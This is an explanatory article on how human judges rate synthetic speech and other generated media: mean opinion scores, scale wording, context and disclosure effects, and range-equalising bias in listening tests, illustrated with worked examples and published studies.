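# Human evaluation of generated speech, talking faces and media descriptions: rating scales, preference tests and their biases

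## What judges are asked and how their ratings become a score

In human evaluation of generated media, people judge the output of systems that produce speech, talking faces or descriptions. Text-to-speech systems turn text into spoken audio. Talking-face systems produce video of a real or invented person whose lips, and often head and eyes, move in time with a soundtrack. Captioning systems write descriptions, such as a sentence about a photograph, an account of a film scene for a blind viewer or a note that a recording contains a dog barking in the rain. Researchers play or show the output to people, ask them to rate or compare it, and turn their answers into numbers. They often use these numbers to decide which system to present as better in a paper.

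A sample is one clip, video or description. A judge is a person who rates or compares samples, and a panel is a group of judges. A system is whatever produced a set of samples, whether a program or a human speaker or writer.

Software can do part of the checking. For instance, a speech recogniser can transcribe a synthetic voice and count the wrong words. But one input can have many right outputs. A speaker can stress different words of the same sentence, and two people will rarely write the same caption for a photograph, though both may be right. A program that measures distance from a single reference gives lower scores to good work that differs from it. Optimising for what a program can count also has side effects. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that models optimised for transcription accuracy tend to become monotone.

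Another, simpler reason for human tests is that the users are people. For this reason, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide for reviewers, argue that papers about speech synthesis should normally include a test with human listeners. They accept exceptions, such as a language with too few native listeners to recruit. They also want the panel to match the audience, so that a voice for language learners is rated by language learners.

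### Four attributes

Judges in most tests assess one or more of four attributes. Naturalness is how closely generated speech resembles a person's in sound, rhythm and intonation, or how closely a generated face resembles a person's in movement. Realism is how convincingly a sample passes for a recording of a real person or event. Relevance is how well the output fits its input and the need it serves. Correctness is the absence of errors, such as wrong words or pronunciation in speech, or details in a description that are not in the media.

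For speech, naturalness and realism mean nearly the same thing. *SEAM* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech for languages with little recorded material, describes realism as "acoustic naturalness" and reserves its top grade for speech that nobody could distinguish from a professional human speaker's. The two are easier to separate for faces, since a cartoon character can move naturally without looking real. Relevance also differs from correctness, since a caption that describes the wallpaper behind a wedding party may contain no mistakes and still be useless to the person who needs it.

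Judges have trouble rating attributes separately, and the instructions do not always help. In *NüshuVoice* (2026), a speech system for Nüshu, an endangered women's script from southern China, judges rated naturalness and intelligibility on separate scales, and had to ignore whether the content was correct when rating naturalness. But both scales used the same descriptions for each score, and the lowest was "unintelligible or severely degraded", so a judge who could not make out the syllables could reasonably give the lowest score on both.

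Cooper and colleagues call naturalness underspecified because impressions of it depend on the context and the listener. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of automated speech evaluators, also uses "underspecified" to describe a prompt that requests only a verdict on overall naturalness. In *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, Bailly, André and colleagues argue that nobody can define good speech apart from its use. They point out that for an animated character or a robot, human likeness may matter less than a voice that suits the body.

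### Rating on five labelled steps

The usual way to collect judgments is absolute category rating. A judge hears or sees each sample on its own, in random order, and gives it one of five labels from "bad" to "excellent". Researchers then convert the labels to the numbers 1 to 5.

Telephone engineers developed the method to find out how good a call sounded to the person on the other end. Its standard form is *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known as P.800, from ITU-T, the arm of the United Nations telecommunication agency that writes technical standards. The current text, from August 1996, replaced an earlier standard, P.80, and is still in force. It requires the talker to sit in a quiet room with a volume of 30 to 120 cubic metres, reverberation under half a second and background noise below 30 decibels, so that any fault a listener hears probably comes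 from the telephone line.

Some researchers write a fuller description beside each label. The table paraphrases the descriptions that judges in *SEAM* used to rate the realism of speech.

| Score | Label | Realism of speech in *SEAM* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent | Nobody could tell it from a professional human speaker |
| 4 | Good | Largely natural, with small faults such as a slightly robotic tone |
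| 3 | Fair | Noticeable faults such as odd pauses, but fully intelligible |
| 2 | Poor | Severe articulation errors or stuttering; partly unintelligible |
| 1 | Bad | Highly robotic, garbled or impossible to understand |

Absolute category rating can also be used for video. ITU-T's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) includes it among its procedures, so researchers evaluating talking faces have a standard to follow.

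P.800 concerns the quality of a telephone transmission. The Blizzard Challenge, a long-running comparative evaluation of text-to-speech systems, kept the P.800 rating for overall quality and adapted it to naturalness and to similarity with a target speaker. In *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic Pashto, judges rate "how natural the speech sounds, as if from a native target-language speaker", but they still answer with the telephone labels. "Excellent" does not quite answer "how natural?", so each judge has to decide what it means. Cooper and colleagues want papers to cite the Blizzard protocol for naturalness and P.800 for quality. They add that many papers report "naturalness" when the question to listeners used a different word.

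### Likert scales and single items

In 1932, Rensis Likert published a method for measuring attitudes. Respondents mark how far they agree with each of several statements on one topic, and the researcher adds up the answers. Papers often call any five-step question a "Likert scale", but Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, insist that "scale" refers to the set of statements. One statement with five possible answers is a single item with a five-option response format.

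A true Likert scale for a synthetic voice might have four statements: the voice sounds like a person; the rhythm suits the sentence; the voice sounds mechanical; the voice would be pleasant for an hour. Suppose a judge answers 4, 4, 2 and 3, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement. The third statement is negative, so the researcher reverses its score (6 − 2 = 4) and adds the four scores (4 + 4 + 4 + 3) to get 15, out of a possible range of 4 to 20. An absolute category rating has no statement to agree with and no set of scores to add, so it is neither a Likert scale nor, strictly, a Likert item.

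The distinction has practical consequences. A slip on one statement tends to average out over several, and several statements can cover more sides of an attitude than one. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items with five to nine response options each, and a check that the answers hang together. In four years of papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction, they found only 3 of 110 that combined a properly designed scale with proper statistics. (They concede that their own earlier work had the same faults.)

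How much of this criticism applies to speech tests is debatable. The research that Schrum and colleagues review allows a single item when the thing measured is simple and has one dimension. The complaint that "naturalness" is underspecified suggests that it doesn't meet this condition. A judge in a listening test rates hundreds of samples, so random slips average out, but averaging cannot recover aspects of the attribute that the question doesn't cover.

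Asking more questions also takes more time. Schrum and colleagues estimate that answering one item takes two to three seconds. For 600 samples, one question therefore takes 20 to 30 minutes to answer and four questions take 80 to 120, not counting listening time. Quality labels also avoid a known weakness of agree-disagree statements, which is that people tend to agree. In one experiment that Schrum and colleagues describe, 60% of participants agreed with a statement, and 60% also agreed with a negative rewording of it.

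### From ratings to a mean opinion score

The mean opinion score, or MOS, is the average of the ratings. For n ratings r₁ to rₙ:

MOS = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Researchers calculate it for one sample or for all the samples of a system. Because a different panel would have given a somewhat different average, the score needs a margin of error. The simple margin starts from the standard deviation s, which measures how far the ratings lie from their average:

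s = √( [(r₁ − MOS)² + … + (rₙ − MOS)²] / (n − 1) )

95% confidence interval = MOS ± t × s / √n

If researchers repeated the test many times with new judges from the same population, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the average that the whole population would give. The multiplier t depends on the number of ratings and is 2.26 for ten. According to *confidence interval*, a glossary entry from the software company Fora Soft, some standards always use 1.96, while others use a larger value for small panels, such as 2.07 for 24 people and 2.14 for 15.

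Here are invented ratings from ten judges, each of whom heard one sample from system A and one from system B.

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 41 |
| System B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 39 |

System A has a MOS of 41 / 10 = 4.1. The squared distances from 4.1 add up to 2.9, so s = √(2.9 / 9) = 0.57. The margin is 2.26 × 0.57 / √10 = 0.41, and the interval runs from 3.69 to 4.51.

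System B has a MOS of 3.9. Its squared distances add up to 16.9, so s = √(16.9 / 9) = 1.37, the margin is 0.98 and the interval runs from 2.92 to 4.88. With the multiplier 1.96, the margins would shrink to 0.35 and 0.85, which is too narrow for such a small panel.

The two systems differ by 0.2, which is less than either margin of error, so ten ratings each are too few to tell which is better. The calculation also treats every rating as independent, so the interval is too narrow when the same judges rate many samples.

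In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026), fifteen native Japanese speakers each rated 656 samples. Natural speech scored 3.49 ± 0.09, while the same kind of speech with light clipping, which cuts off the peaks of the sound wave, scored 1.73 ± 0.04. The gap is much larger than the margins. But someone who saw only the 3.49 might think it came from a middling synthetic voice rather than undamaged human speech. Cooper and colleagues say that a single MOS obtained in isolation is not meaningful.

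### What the average loses

Half the judges rated system B excellent and one rated it bad, while nearly all rated system A good. A table that gives only the means, 4.1 and 3.9, doesn't show this. A developer would want to know that one listener in ten can't bear a voice, even if its mean is close to that of a voice everybody finds acceptable.

Averaging also assumes that the step from "good" to "excellent" is as large as the step from "fair" to "good", but the labels only have an order. If "excellent" were two steps above "good", and so worth 6 instead of 5, system A would score 4.3 and system B 4.4, reversing their ranking. The median, the middle value, doesn't depend on this assumption, and it also favours system B, by 4.5 to 4. Because the step sizes are unknown, Cooper and colleagues recommend statistical tests that use only the order of the ratings.

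The average also leaves out who gave each rating. The five people who gave system B top marks might all come from one region and the others from another, and the average would then describe neither group.

In a preference test, a judge hears two samples, usually of the same sentence, and chooses the better one. If the ten judges chose in line with their ratings, system B would win by five votes to four with one tie, although system A has the higher MOS. This is because every vote counts the same, however strong the preference, while judge 10's rating of 1 pulls down B's average. Graded versions record some of that strength. In *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic speech, judges also marked pairs from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), and ITU-T added a graded comparison procedure to P.800 in 1996. Bailly and colleagues report that in the latest Blizzard Challenge, close comparisons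 of the same sentence still exposed weaknesses in voices that single ratings could not distinguish from human recordings. However, a win does not show whether either voice was good.

Neither kind of test records the reasons for a judge's answers. Judge 10 may have marked system B down for a mangled surname, a click in the audio or a dislike of the speaker. Cooper and colleagues warn that how much people like a speaker affects their ratings of naturalness. Researchers who need the reasons can ask about separate attributes or invite comments. They can also use an audience response system, in which judges click whenever something sounds wrong. The clicks cluster around the word or pause at fault, so a developer can find it and listen to it.

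## Choosing what to rate and wording the question

A clip can sound natural and still be poor in quality, so the ranking of two clips can depend on how judges read the question. Suppose they rate a woman phoning from a windy street, with half her words lost to the wind, and a clear but obviously synthetic voice from an early satellite-navigation system. Judges who think the question is about human likeness give the caller 5 and the machine 2, while those who think it is about sound quality give them 2 and 5. The caller wins by an average of 3.8 to 3.2 if six judges in ten rate human likeness, but the machine wins by the same margin if only four do.

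*Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from Interspeech and the Speech Synthesis Workshop in 2021 and 2022. Most gave no scale labels, step size or instructions, and many did not make clear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. In these papers, recordings of real people scored higher on average for quality than for naturalness. This is odd, since real speech should be as natural as speech gets, but perhaps an actor reading unconnected sentences sounds stilted even when the recording is excellent.

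The surveyed papers also differed in their judges and clips, so the survey alone cannot show that wording caused the gap. Kirkland and colleagues therefore ran several listening tests with the same clips, changing only the step size and the instructions about what to rate. Both changes altered the mean scores of only some systems. Such uneven shifts can change the ranking, whereas adding 0.2 to every system's score would not, and readers cannot correct for them by subtracting a constant. Other experiments, which varied recruitment as well as instructions, produced at least three different rankings of the same three systems.

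"Naturalness" also means different things in different tests. In *PashtoTTS-Bench*, judges rate naturalness "regardless of any content errors or mispronunciations". In *Emilia2* (2026), a dataset for generating long recordings, judges must consider pronunciation when they rate naturalness, along with prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech), continuity and audible faults. A voice that gets one surname wrong could earn a 5 under the Pashto instructions and a 4 under those in *Emilia2*. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) asks "How natural does the speech sample sound?" and treats the answer as a single combined measure of signal quality, noise and prosody, so a low score could come from any of the three.

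Instructions can have a much larger effect when judges count faults. Tånnander, Edlund and Gustafson (2024), in *Revisiting Three Text-to-Speech Synthesis Experiments with a Web-Based Audience Response System*, describe an early test with the click method. One group of listeners clicked when they couldn't understand something, a second when something irritated them, and a third when something was not entirely correct. The first group clicked about a tenth as often as either of the others, but all three agreed on where in the recording the problems were.

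The right question depends on the claim that the researchers want to support. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that adapts to a new speaker, which needs a test of similarity to that speaker. A paper about the pronunciation of difficult words needs test sentences that contain those words. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners judged how human each voice sounded and which agent they would rather talk to in that conversation, and the two results diverged. Earlier research had found that people tend to like human-sounding voices more, so a developer might easily have used one question in place of the other.

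In 2021, Tånnander and Edlund compared ways of slowing down synthetic speech. Judges asked about naturalness might well mark slow speech down for being slow, so the researchers asked 64 people to imagine that they had requested a very slow reading and to rate how well each of eight versions matched their expectations, from "very poorly" to "very well". A human reading slowly was rated highest. The lowest-rated version had pauses of several seconds at commas and full stops, and was included to check that judges were paying attention. In the 2024 paper, listeners were briefly told that the speech would be slow, and clicked when they heard anything they disliked. Tånnander and colleagues concluded that the click method suits slow speech badly, and that framing and instructions need great care.

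### Steps and labels

Half-point steps turn a five-option scale into one with nine options, which can change the average rating. Suppose judges' private impressions of an excellent voice are spread evenly between 4.5 and 5. With whole steps, they all round up to 5, and the mean is 5.0. With half steps, those below 4.75 choose 4.5 and the rest choose 5, for a mean of 4.75. If their impressions were spread evenly between 4 and 5, rounding up and rounding down would cancel out, and both scales would give 4.5. So the step size can matter for one system and not for another, which is consistent with what Kirkland and colleagues found, although another mechanism may explain their result. The difference is most likely to show near the top of the scale, where modern voices tend to score.

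*Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models* (2024) prints its complete rating instructions, which few papers do. They told judges to wear headphones in a quiet room, ignore grammar and content, and rate each voice from 1 ("very unnatural") to 5 ("very natural") in half-point steps. But the list of ratings below the instructions ran from "Bad" to "Excellent", with no labels for the half points. A judge who found a voice very natural but rather unpleasant therefore had to decide whether 5 meant "very natural" or "Excellent".

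The steps of a scale can also be mislabelled. On the telephone scale, 1 is "bad" and 2 is "poor". *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (Clark, Silen and colleagues, 2019) lists its labels, from lowest to highest, as "poor", "bad", "fair", "good" and "excellent". The swap probably had little effect on the results, because few clips scored near the bottom, but it would matter in a test of badly damaged speech.

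*Emilia2* describes each whole step of its naturalness scale in a sentence, which leaves judges less room for their own interpretations. A 4 means mostly natural speech with only minor defects, and a 3 means defects that are clearly noticeable but don't disrupt listening. Judges rate separately how faithfully the speech follows its instruction, so a natural-sounding clip in the wrong mood can score 5 for naturalness and 1 for following the instruction. The lowest step of the naturalness scale, like that of *NüshuVoice*, still mixes naturalness with intelligibility.

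### How much the judge hears

Most tests play single sentences. Pine, Lothian and colleagues (2025), in *Practical & Contextual Speech Synthesis Evaluation*, object that the results lack context. Audiobook listeners hear sentences in order, and a sentence that sounds fine by itself can stress the wrong word given the sentence before it.

Clark and colleagues, at Google, measured how this affects scores. They used 103 news paragraphs, averaging three sentences each, in two versions: one recorded by a person and one spoken by a synthetic voice that generated each sentence independently of the others. Crowd workers rated the naturalness of single sentences, then of whole paragraphs. In another setup, they heard or read the opening of a paragraph and rated how appropriate the next part was as a continuation. Each clip received eight ratings. The table ranks the results for synthetic speech.

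| What judges heard | Question | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A synthetic sentence after one or two synthetic sentences | Appropriateness | 1 (highest) |
| A synthetic sentence after reading the previous one as text | Appropriateness | 2 |
| A synthetic sentence alone | Naturalness | 3 |
| A whole synthetic paragraph | Naturalness | 4 |
| A synthetic sentence after a human-voiced one | Appropriateness | 5 (lowest) |

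The same synthetic clips ranked near the top when they followed a synthetic voice and at the bottom when they followed a human one. Clark and colleagues think judges were partly rating how well each clip matched the sound of what came before it. That explanation is convincing for these two rows, because neither the clips nor the question changed. The gap between sentences in context and sentences alone is harder to interpret, because judges rated appropriateness in one case and naturalness in the other, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

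Clark and colleagues suggest that synthetic paragraphs scored lower than their own sentences because a rating depends heavily on the worst moment in a clip, and a longer clip has more chances of a bad moment. Human recordings of paragraphs scored slightly higher than human recordings of single sentences, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that longer clips demand more of the judges and so receive lower marks. A person reading a paragraph links its sentences together, which the synthetic voice could not do.

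The researchers then checked whether sentence scores could predict the paragraph score, using the correlation coefficient r, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The paragraph score had a correlation of 0.30 with the mean of its sentences, 0.27 with the last sentence, 0.23 with the worst and 0.35 with the best. It had no reliable relation to the first two sentences or to the paragraph's length in words. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even the highest one (0.345 before rounding) accounts for only 12% of the variation in paragraph scores. The worst sentence predicted the paragraph score slightly less well than the best one, the opposite of what one would expect if the worst moment determined the rating.

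These correlations probably understate the true relation. With eight ratings each, the sentence and paragraph scores are both noisy, and that noise pulls r toward zero. Even so, it would be unwise to estimate how a paragraph sounds from ratings of its sentences. Clark and colleagues say that the paragraph score has to come from judges who hear the paragraph.

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with read conversations between two speakers. Recorded human turns scored 4.6 to 4.7. Synthetic turns scored 3.8 to 4.0 alone and 4.3 to 4.4 after a synthetic turn by the other speaker, so the apparent gap with human speech shrank from around 0.75 to around 0.3. Synthetic turns scored lower after a human turn than after a synthetic one, but no lower than when rated alone, perhaps because judges compare two different speakers less closely. Clark and colleagues recommend combining several tests,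 or rating whole paragraphs if money is short and the paragraphs are not too long.

Newer tests of conversational speech use longer clips and have listeners rate parts of them separately. In *KABURI-TTS* (2026), a system that generates both sides of a conversation, crowd workers heard clips of 25 to 40 seconds and separately rated the naturalness of each utterance, the naturalness of the connection between utterances, and how easily they could hear the content. Two fluent speakers who keep answering half a second too late would do well on the first question and badly on the second. In *DialoSpeech* (2025), 30 native speakers also judged complete stretches of dialogue, but its "spontaneity" rating combines how natural, lifelike and engaging the dialogue sounds, so it is unclear how to rate a dialogue that sounds natural but dull.

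Judges can't always confine themselves to the part they are supposed to rate. In *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor* (2026), at least five people rated each conversation, which lasted 49 seconds on average. They gave one score for the human likeness of the whole exchange and another for the artificial speaker alone. The raters heard both speakers for both scores, so the researchers accept that the score for the artificial speaker also reflects turn-taking and fillers such as "um". This is arguably right for a voice assistant, since interrupting people is a fault in an assistant.

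Researchers evaluating recordings of several minutes have to choose between rating the whole recording and rating parts of it. In *Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models*, judges rated slices, and each score is based on 1,200 ratings (24 for each slice from 50 prompts). Scores for successive slices can reveal that a voice deteriorates, but a judge who hears only one slice won't notice that the narrator has gradually come to sound like a different person. In *Emilia2*, judges hear the complete recording, which catches this drift but gives developers only one score for several minutes of speech.

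Having listeners click when they hear a fault avoids some of this trade-off. Tånnander and colleagues played 32 people two texts of about three minutes each. As a check, they planted an error in each text, such as a repeated first syllable in the name "Carl". People click at least half a second late, even for a simple beep, so a developer looks for the fault in the second before a cluster of clicks. The researchers found the method very useful for long recordings. Television engineers similarly used continuous ratings for programmes of 30 and 60 minutes.

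### Telling judges where a sample came from

In the tests so far, judges rated what they heard without being told who or what had made it. Telling them the source adds to what they are judging, as a study of radio voices illustrates. In May and June 2026, the research firm Crowd React Media played two scripts, a station promotion and a Mother's Day reminder, to 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45. Half heard a professional voice actor and half heard an AI voice, and the firm told them which only afterwards. Radio Ink's *Study* gives the results, except for the last row, which is calculated by subtraction.

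| Answer | Human voice | AI voice |
|---|---|---|
| Found the first clip appealing, before disclosure | 60% | 61% |
| Thought the voice was human | 59% | 55% |
| Felt more favourable after disclosure | 48% | 25% |
| Felt less favourable after disclosure | 4% | 20% |
| Reported no change | 48% | 55% |

With about 663 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages near 50% is about five points, so the four-point gap in the second row could easily be chance. Before disclosure, only one attribute separated the voices reliably: 33% described the human voice as funny, and 26% described the AI voice that way. After disclosure, those who felt more favourable outnumbered those who felt less favourable by 44 points in the human group and by 5 in the AI group. Radio Online's *Study* reports that the changes were statistically significant. People who disliked the AI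 voice mostly complained about trust rather than sound; one felt that the station was "lying to listeners".

Since the two voices had scored almost equally, learning their source most likely caused the split. But the figures after disclosure are people's own reports of a change, not second ratings on the original scale. Each group was also told the true source, so the effect of the voice can't be separated from the effect of the label. To separate them, researchers would need to test both the human and the AI voice under each label.

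The study also shows that wording matters, because the same listeners appeared to welcome AI voices or resent them depending on the question. When asked for their general feeling about AI voices in advertising and media, 44% were positive and 26% negative. When asked how they would feel about a station that used such voices, 21% said more favourable and 33% less favourable.

Experiments on music come closer to isolating the label's effect, because researchers can play identical audio and change only who is said to have made it. In one such experiment, described in the review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, listeners liked human-sounding classical excerpts less when they believed an AI had composed them, but the AI label did not consistently reduce liking for electronic music. The penalty seems to depend on whether people expect a human behind that kind of work, so subtracting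 a fixed "AI penalty" from every blind score would be a mistake.

Experiments that use only human-made items can measure the effect of a label but not that of the true source, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out. The paper also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Readers trusted a profile less when they thought an AI had written it, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Many listening tests hide human recordings among synthetic clips, and if the instructions mention this, judges may start trying to spot the synthetic ones. However, the Airbnb result concerns trust in written text and may not carry over to ratings of sound.

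Judges still guess whether a voice is AI-generated when nobody tells them. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners could not accurately separate AI voices from human recordings under certain conditions, and they leaned toward calling cloned voices human. *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults* allows for this by describing a video's narrator as AI to one group of viewers, as human to a second and as unknown to a third, and telling a fourth group nothing. The researchers expected the lowest ratings from viewers told that the narrator was AI. The fourth group gives a baseline for what people assume when nobody raises the subject.

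AI narration does well in blind tests of audiobooks. In *Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, listeners rated AI narrators and professional actors almost the same. SSRS, a research firm, tested 1,005 fiction listeners in May 2026 and found that they favoured AI productions over human narration. An AI audiobook company paid for that test, and the AI productions used several voices, which may partly explain the preference. According to Podnews' *Listeners prefer AI voices, claim two studies*, 31% had said they were likely to listen to AI narration before hearing any, and 65% said so afterwards, while 61% thought the AI was human. These blind scores are good evidence about the sound, but a publisher who has to print "narrated by AI" on the cover would learn more from a test in which judges see that notice.

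### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a company has built a voice for customer-service calls and wants to show that the voice adapts its tone to the caller. Asking listeners "How natural does the speech sample sound?" would measure naturalness instead. Here is an invented question that could replace it.

| Part | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Context | None | "A customer has found that the shop charged her twice. You will hear her complaint, then the agent's reply." |
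| Unit | "The speech sample" | "Rate the agent's whole reply." |
| Attribute | "How natural" | "How well does the agent's tone of voice suit what the customer has just said?" |
| What to ignore | Not stated | "Ignore the choice of words and any background noise." |
| Labels | Bad, poor, fair, good, excellent | 5: suits her complaint throughout; 4: suits it, with one small lapse; 3: suits it in some places and not in others; 2: mostly unsuitable; 1: clashes with it throughout |

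Every system should answer the same recording of a customer, and the voice should be real because real customers will be calling. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that a real voice will lower the scores of synthetic agents, but the comparison between systems remains fair because they all answer the same recording. The judges shouldn't be told which agents are synthetic while they are rating. When they finish, they can guess, so that the researchers know how many had worked it out.

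Whether callers can understand the agent needs its own question, such as "How easily could you make out the agent's words?", with its own labels. Otherwise a judge who misses a word in an appropriate, sympathetic reply has to weigh the missing word against the sympathetic tone in a single rating. Playing the caller's complaint before each reply also makes the test longer. If the complaint lasts eight seconds and the reply seven, 300 replies take 75 minutes to play instead of 35.

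## How the other samples in a test change a rating

Judges decide what "good" means partly from the other samples in the test. The same recording of a voice can seem good after an hour of robotic voices and poor after an hour of audiobook narrators. Much of this effect comes from range-equalising bias, the tendency to spread ratings over the whole scale whatever the true range of quality.

The bias builds up as the test goes on. At the start, judges don't know how good or bad the samples will be. After ten or twenty they have a rough idea, and they begin to keep 5 for the best samples and 1 for the worst. Everything else has to fit in between. If judges did this completely, and q were a judge's private impression of a voice from 0 to 100, the rating would be:

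rating = 1 + 4 × (q − lowest q in the test) / (highest q in the test − lowest q in the test)

The table applies the formula to three invented voices. The wide test also includes many other voices, with q ranging from 10 to 90. In the narrow test, judges hear only these three.

| Voice | Private impression (q) | Rating in the wide test | Rating in the narrow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
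| B | 80 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 70 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Voice C's rating falls from "good" to "bad" although the voice hasn't changed, and the gap between B and C grows from 0.5 to 2.0. Stretching the scale can widen the gaps between voices but can't change their order. Real judges stretch the scale less than this because they remember bad voices they have heard outside the test, so they might give C a 2 or 3 in the narrow test.

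### Cutting a test down to the best systems

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured the effect on real voices in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started from existing ratings of 187 systems, which listeners had rated together in one large test. The systems covered more than a decade of text-to-speech and voice conversion (software that makes one speaker sound like another), and some of the 187 were recordings of people.

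The researchers sorted the systems by their original scores and kept about the top half, then halved the list three more times. They ran a new test at each stage with the same recordings. Each time they halved the number of systems, they doubled the number of samples each listener heard per system, so every listener rated between 176 and 186 samples. Nobody could take part in more than one of the new tests.

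The next table gives the results. A significant pair is two systems whose scores differ by too much to attribute to chance. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the top 11 systems in each new test matches their original order, where 1 means the order is identical.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest drop from original score | Significant pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation for the top 11 |
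|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

BC2011-G, an entry in the 2011 Blizzard Challenge that came last in the narrowest test, dropped the most, by 1.28 points. Many samples from the top 11 systems received a 1 in the narrowest test, though none had in the original test. But high ratings were still much more common than low ones, so judges kept some sense of absolute quality while they spread their ratings over more of the scale. A few systems gained, and the recordings of a professional audiobook reader gained the most, 0.15 points.

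The top 11 systems form 55 pairs, and the original test separated the systems in only two of them. Those two pairs kept their order in the new tests, so the only systems that changed places were ones the original test could not separate. The falling rank correlation therefore suggests that the original order of the best systems was largely unreliable. The correlation is a rough measure, though, because with 11 systems it has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant. The value of 0.31 could be chance, and 0.63 is barely significant.

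Cooper and Yamagishi advise researchers who want to distinguish between similar systems to keep the range of quality in a test fairly small. The drawback is that the weakest system will get a low score, even if it is good.

### What else changed between the tests

The old and new tests differed in their listeners as well as their range of systems. All 200 new listeners were native English speakers. The paper does not describe the 304 original listeners, but they were apparently Japanese. If so, the change of listeners may explain some of the changes in ratings.

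In *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (Huang, Violeta and colleagues, 2023), Japanese listeners tended to give higher naturalness scores than English listeners and could hardly tell the best converted voices from real singers. English listeners separated the systems on naturalness about as well with 120 ratings per system as Japanese listeners did with 360. If the same is true of speech, a Japanese panel would have scored the 187 systems generously and found few differences among the best. Replacing that panel with native speakers would then lower scores and produce more significant differences between pairs of systems, even if no systems were removed.

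Some evidence suggests that a change of listeners does not fully explain the change in ratings. In *Voice Conversion Challenge 2020* (2020), Japanese and English listeners took identical tests of converted speech, and their scores correlated at 0.965 or higher. But those systems ranged from barely intelligible to very good, so the listeners could still have disagreed about the best few. The systems that gained points in Cooper and Yamagishi's new tests are better evidence, because no system should have gained if the new panel had simply been stricter about everything.

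BC2011-G's position is harder to explain by stretching, which doesn't change the order of the systems. It was among the best 11 of 187 systems in the original test but came 34th in the test of 46, according to Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, the report of a contest for programs that predict human ratings. At least 23 systems that had ranked below it must therefore have overtaken it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error on 304 ratings is only about 0.1. The largest drop in each of the four new tests belonged to a system from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, so those voices may share a fault that native speakers mind more, such as misplaced stress. Having a native panel rate all 187 systems would test this guess.

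The count of significant pairs has another weakness. Cooper and Yamagishi used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate, usually 5%, by the number of pairs compared, so each pair needs stronger evidence when there are more pairs. With 187 systems there are 17,391 pairs, and a difference is significant only if chance would produce it no more than about three times in a million. With 11 systems there are 55 pairs, and the threshold is about nine times in ten thousand. They do not say whether they divided by all the pairs in each test or only by those in the subset they were examining. If they used all the pairs, some of the rise from 2 to 25 significant pairs comes from the less strict threshold. The number of ratings can't explain the first part of the rise, because the test of 93 systems produced 11 significant pairs with fewer than half as many ratings per system as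 the original.

The two narrowest tests make a fairer comparison because native English speakers took both and every system received 384 ratings in each. BC2011-G scored 0.89 below its original score among 23 systems and 1.28 below it among 11, so it lost another 0.39 when 12 other systems were removed. It was the lowest-ranked synthetic voice both times, so the bottom of the range had not changed, but the mix of systems had. Human recordings made up five of the 11 remaining systems, and a flawed voice probably sounded worse beside them. (The instructions told listeners that every voice was computer-generated, including those five.) Only 24 people took the narrowest test, so a few severe listeners could also account for part of the loss. The full 1.28-point drop probably reflects both the change of listeners and the change in the other systems.

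### Adding better voices

An old system's score can also fall when better systems are added to the test. In *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022), listeners rated the best representative of each older technology in the 2013 Blizzard Challenge alongside four modern combinations of neural networks. The older systems scored one point lower than in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi's account of the study, their order stayed the same, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

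The range formula can't fully explain this result. Blizzard tests normally include human recordings, so the top of the range was already set in 2013. The modern voices added more samples near the top. Judges also tend to use the steps of a scale about equally often, so when good samples become common, judges rate some of them a step lower and rate the older voices lower too. This leaves less of the scale for showing differences among the older voices.

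Le Maguer, King and Harte followed this with four more experiments. Their main finding was that both lower-quality and higher-quality systems shift the scores of the others, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an announcement from ADAPT, the Irish research centre where two of them worked. A MOS therefore behaves like a relative score, even though the method that produces it has "absolute" in its name.

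### The same system in three papers

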